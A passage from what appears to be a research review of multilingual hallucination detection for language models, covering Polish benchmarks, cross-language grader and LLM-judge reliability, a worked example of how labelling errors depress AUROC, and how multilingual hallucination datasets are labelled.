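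Native-language benchmarks would make such comparisons easier, and two of them already have results for a regional model. One is the Polish Linguistic and Cultural Competency Benchmark (PLCC), which has 600 hand-written questions. Bielik slightly outscored a far larger DeepSeek model on this test, and *Bielik 11B v3* reports a gain of about 6 points over the previous version. Two of the benchmark's six subjects are grammar and vocabulary, so part of the score reflects command of Polish more than factual knowledge.

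The other benchmark, INCLUDE, covers 44 languages and includes culturally specific questions. According to *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization*, the 11-billion-parameter Bielik base model scores 63.9 in Polish and averages 60.6 across European languages, while the 7-billion-parameter model scores 59.3 in Polish and averages 57.4. Both models score only slightly higher in Polish, and because each language has its own questions, the Polish ones may be easier.

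Both benchmarks measure accuracy, so they show that Bielik has local knowledge but not how well any signal detects it. Testing a probe and semantic entropy on PLCC's four factual subjects and on translated trivia of similar difficulty would show whether the signals' performance depends on where the facts come from.

*MSQA* (2026), another native-language set, records abstentions separately from false claims about a culture. Recording abstentions separately would have avoided the confusion over Gemma's refusals, which Brzezinka's grader often counted as correct.

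### Graders that work better in some languages

Datta and colleagues' text-matching rule accepts only one spelling of each answer. A place name usually has one spelling in English but may have several in Bengali script. This helps explain why the rule was more accurate in English (over 95% of cases) than in other languages (over 88%).

The rule also rejects a correct answer in the wrong language. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so they wrote prompts telling the models not to. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages, labels a reply in the wrong language as a language hallucination, then compares it with the reference answer in the language the model used, if there is one. This helps distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to follow instructions.

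A language model used as a judge can recognise variant spellings, but its accuracy may also vary by language. Yeom and colleagues had people mark 180 answers in each of six languages and compared the results with an automatic judge's. On one open-ended set, the judge marked the same share of answers correct as people did in English and Korean, but its share was 11.3 percentage points too low in Chinese and 14.0 too low in Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, 14 points is about seven answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a bias of that size would make the tested model look much worse in Hindi than in English even if it answered equally well in both.

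Agreement was also lower when the question and answer were in different languages (85%) than when they were in the same language (92%). Experiments that mix languages may therefore have noisier labels than the single-language experiments they are compared with.

Kyriakou and colleagues' judge agreed with people least on Japanese answers, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that Japanese had the most disagreement between people and the model judge of ten languages, at 18.9%. That study labelled the safety of answers, however, and people may disagree with a model about safety for reasons that don't apply to facts.

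*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews an evaluation in which both people and GPT-4 scored models' answers. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.31 on single answers and was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. Yet their rankings of whole models were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Errors on single answers can average out in a ranking, but they do more harm to a hallucination detector, which has to match the label of each answer.

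Newer judges can do much better. In *MSQA*, people checked 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts in nine languages other than English and agreed with 98% of them (95.5% to 100%, depending on the language). *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests AI agents, found that a judge agreed with people almost equally often across eleven languages. On search tasks, agreement fell by at most two verdicts out of 97 in any language. But people had labelled only the English versions, and their labels were assumed to hold for the translations.

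The judge in *MSQA* only had to check whether an answer contained the reference answer. Brzezinka's strict judge had a harder task, because it had to decide whether a statement was true from a one-line prompt that supplied no facts. Any verdict that the software couldn't read counted as "incorrect". GPT-5.2 regraded a sample of the answers in the follow-up, and Brzezinka reports agreement (kappa) of 0.65 overall but only 0.47 for Gemma. Claude had marked 37% of Gemma's answers correct and GPT-5.2 only 20%, mainly because they treated refusals differently.

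### What wrong labels do to a perfect detector

Grading errors lower a detector's AUROC even when the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a detector scores every right answer above every wrong one. The grader marks 6 right answers as wrong and 6 wrong answers as right, an error rate of 12%. Pairing each answer marked right with each answer marked wrong gives 2,500 pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the detector scores the answer marked right higher. It falls below 1 because the detector scores the 6 right answers marked wrong above the 6 wrong answers marked right.

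| Marked right | Marked wrong | Pairs | Pairs that count as correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 really right | 44 really wrong | 1,936 | 1,936 |
| 44 really right | 6 really right | 264 | 132 |
| 6 really wrong | 44 really wrong | 264 | 132 |
| 6 really wrong | 6 really right | 36 | 0 |

In the middle two rows, both answers in each pair are actually of the same kind, so the detector ranks them in the expected order about half the time. In the last row, it ranks every pair correctly, but the wrong labels make every pair count as an error. In total, 2,200 of the 2,500 pairs count as correctly ranked, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. With a 5% error rate, the same detector would score 0.95. A study could therefore report a difference of 0.07 between two languages even though the detector is perfect in both.

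More generally, let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Datta and colleagues' rule probably errs mostly in one direction, by rejecting correct answers with unusual spellings, and this has a different effect. The next example again uses 100 answers per language and a perfect detector.

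| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Really right | 80 | 40 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Measured accuracy | 75% | 28% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The grader widens the accuracy gap from 40 points to 47, while the detector looks slightly better in Bengali than in English. Datta and colleagues' main finding follows the same pattern, with accuracy falling far more than AUROC. But grading errors can't explain most of the accuracy gap. Even if every disagreement in Bengali were a right answer marked wrong, the models' accuracy on capitals would rise only from 28% to about 40%, still far below the 77% in English. Grading errors could more easily explain the small differences in AUROC between languages, which are often 0.05 or less.

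A grader's mistakes may correlate with the detector's scores. If a model gives unusual spellings a low probability, a detector based on token probabilities will score those answers low, and the text-matching rule will mark them wrong. The measured AUROC would then look good even though the system was rejecting correct answers.

### Where hallucination datasets get their labels

Some datasets mark the exact words that are false. Depending on the dataset, these errors come from ordinary model answers or from a model asked to invent them.

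In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition for multilingual hallucination detectors, people marked the false spans in answers from 38 models. Human marking is the most direct approach, but it is expensive, and the annotators often disagreed about which words to mark. The test set has only about 100 to 150 answers per language.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA, which automates the process. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then marked whatever in their answers conflicted with the passage or the reference answer. Labelling cost about $535 and produced nearly 64,000 training examples.

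To check GPT-4o's labels, three people marked 100 of the answers. Overlap is the number of characters that both sides marked divided by the number that either side marked. If one marks "1992" and the other "in 1992", the overlap is 4/7, or 57%. GPT-4o's overlap with the combined human labels was 71%, not far below the 77% between pairs of people. But all 100 answers were in English, so the check doesn't measure the quality of GPT-4o's labels in Basque or Hindi. PsiloQA also excludes refusals, so it is unsuitable for studying when a model should abstain.

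For MultiWikiQHalluA, Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini insert errors, most of them subtle, into correct answers and record where it had changed the text. They then trained detectors on these answers. The Danish detector labelled 90% of tokens correctly on these artificial errors. Its 10% error rate is higher than the hallucination rates it measured for the four larger models in Danish, which were 7% to 8% of tokens. Many of its mistakes may be missed errors rather than false alarms, but a slightly higher false-alarm rate in Icelandic than in English could account for part of the difference in measured hallucination rates between the two languages.

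*Multi-Hall-SA* also uses artificial errors, but with a better check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted matching facts from English and South African-language versions of government texts and made the same change in both, such as turning a deadline of six months into two years. For each language, two native or near-native speakers reviewed 500 pairs of statements. Both reviewers found a fault in 158 of the 2,000 pairs, ranging from 31 in isiZulu to 48 in Sepedi. The labels therefore seem about equally reliable in the four languages.

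| Dataset | Source of the errors | Who marked them | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | Ordinary answers from 38 models | People | Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish, Swedish |
| PsiloQA | Ordinary answers from 24 models | GPT-4o, with a human check in English | The same 14 |
| MultiWikiQHalluA | GPT-5-mini's rewrites | GPT-5-mini | Data in 215 languages, detectors in 30 European ones, results in English, Danish, German and Icelandic |
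| *Multi-Hall-SA* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes | Claude, with human checks in each language | English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi, Sesotho |

A detector that does well on artificial errors may do worse on real ones. GPT-5-mini changes a date because it is instructed to, while a model answering from memory tends to produce the date to which it assigns the highest probability. The artificial sets, like MultiHaluDet's data, are also poor tests of internal signals, because the model being tested did not write the errors.

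Mu-SHROOM's 14 languages don't include Polish, as Brzezinka's first paper says and the list given by Rykov and colleagues confirms. Brzezinka's second paper wrongly lists Mu-SHROOM among datasets that include Polish. It also says that MultiHaluDet covers Polish, but that study used English, French, Bengali and Amharic. Czech is the only Slavic language in Mu-SHROOM or PsiloQA, so neither can be used to test whether a detector finds Bielik's or PLLuM's errors in Polish.
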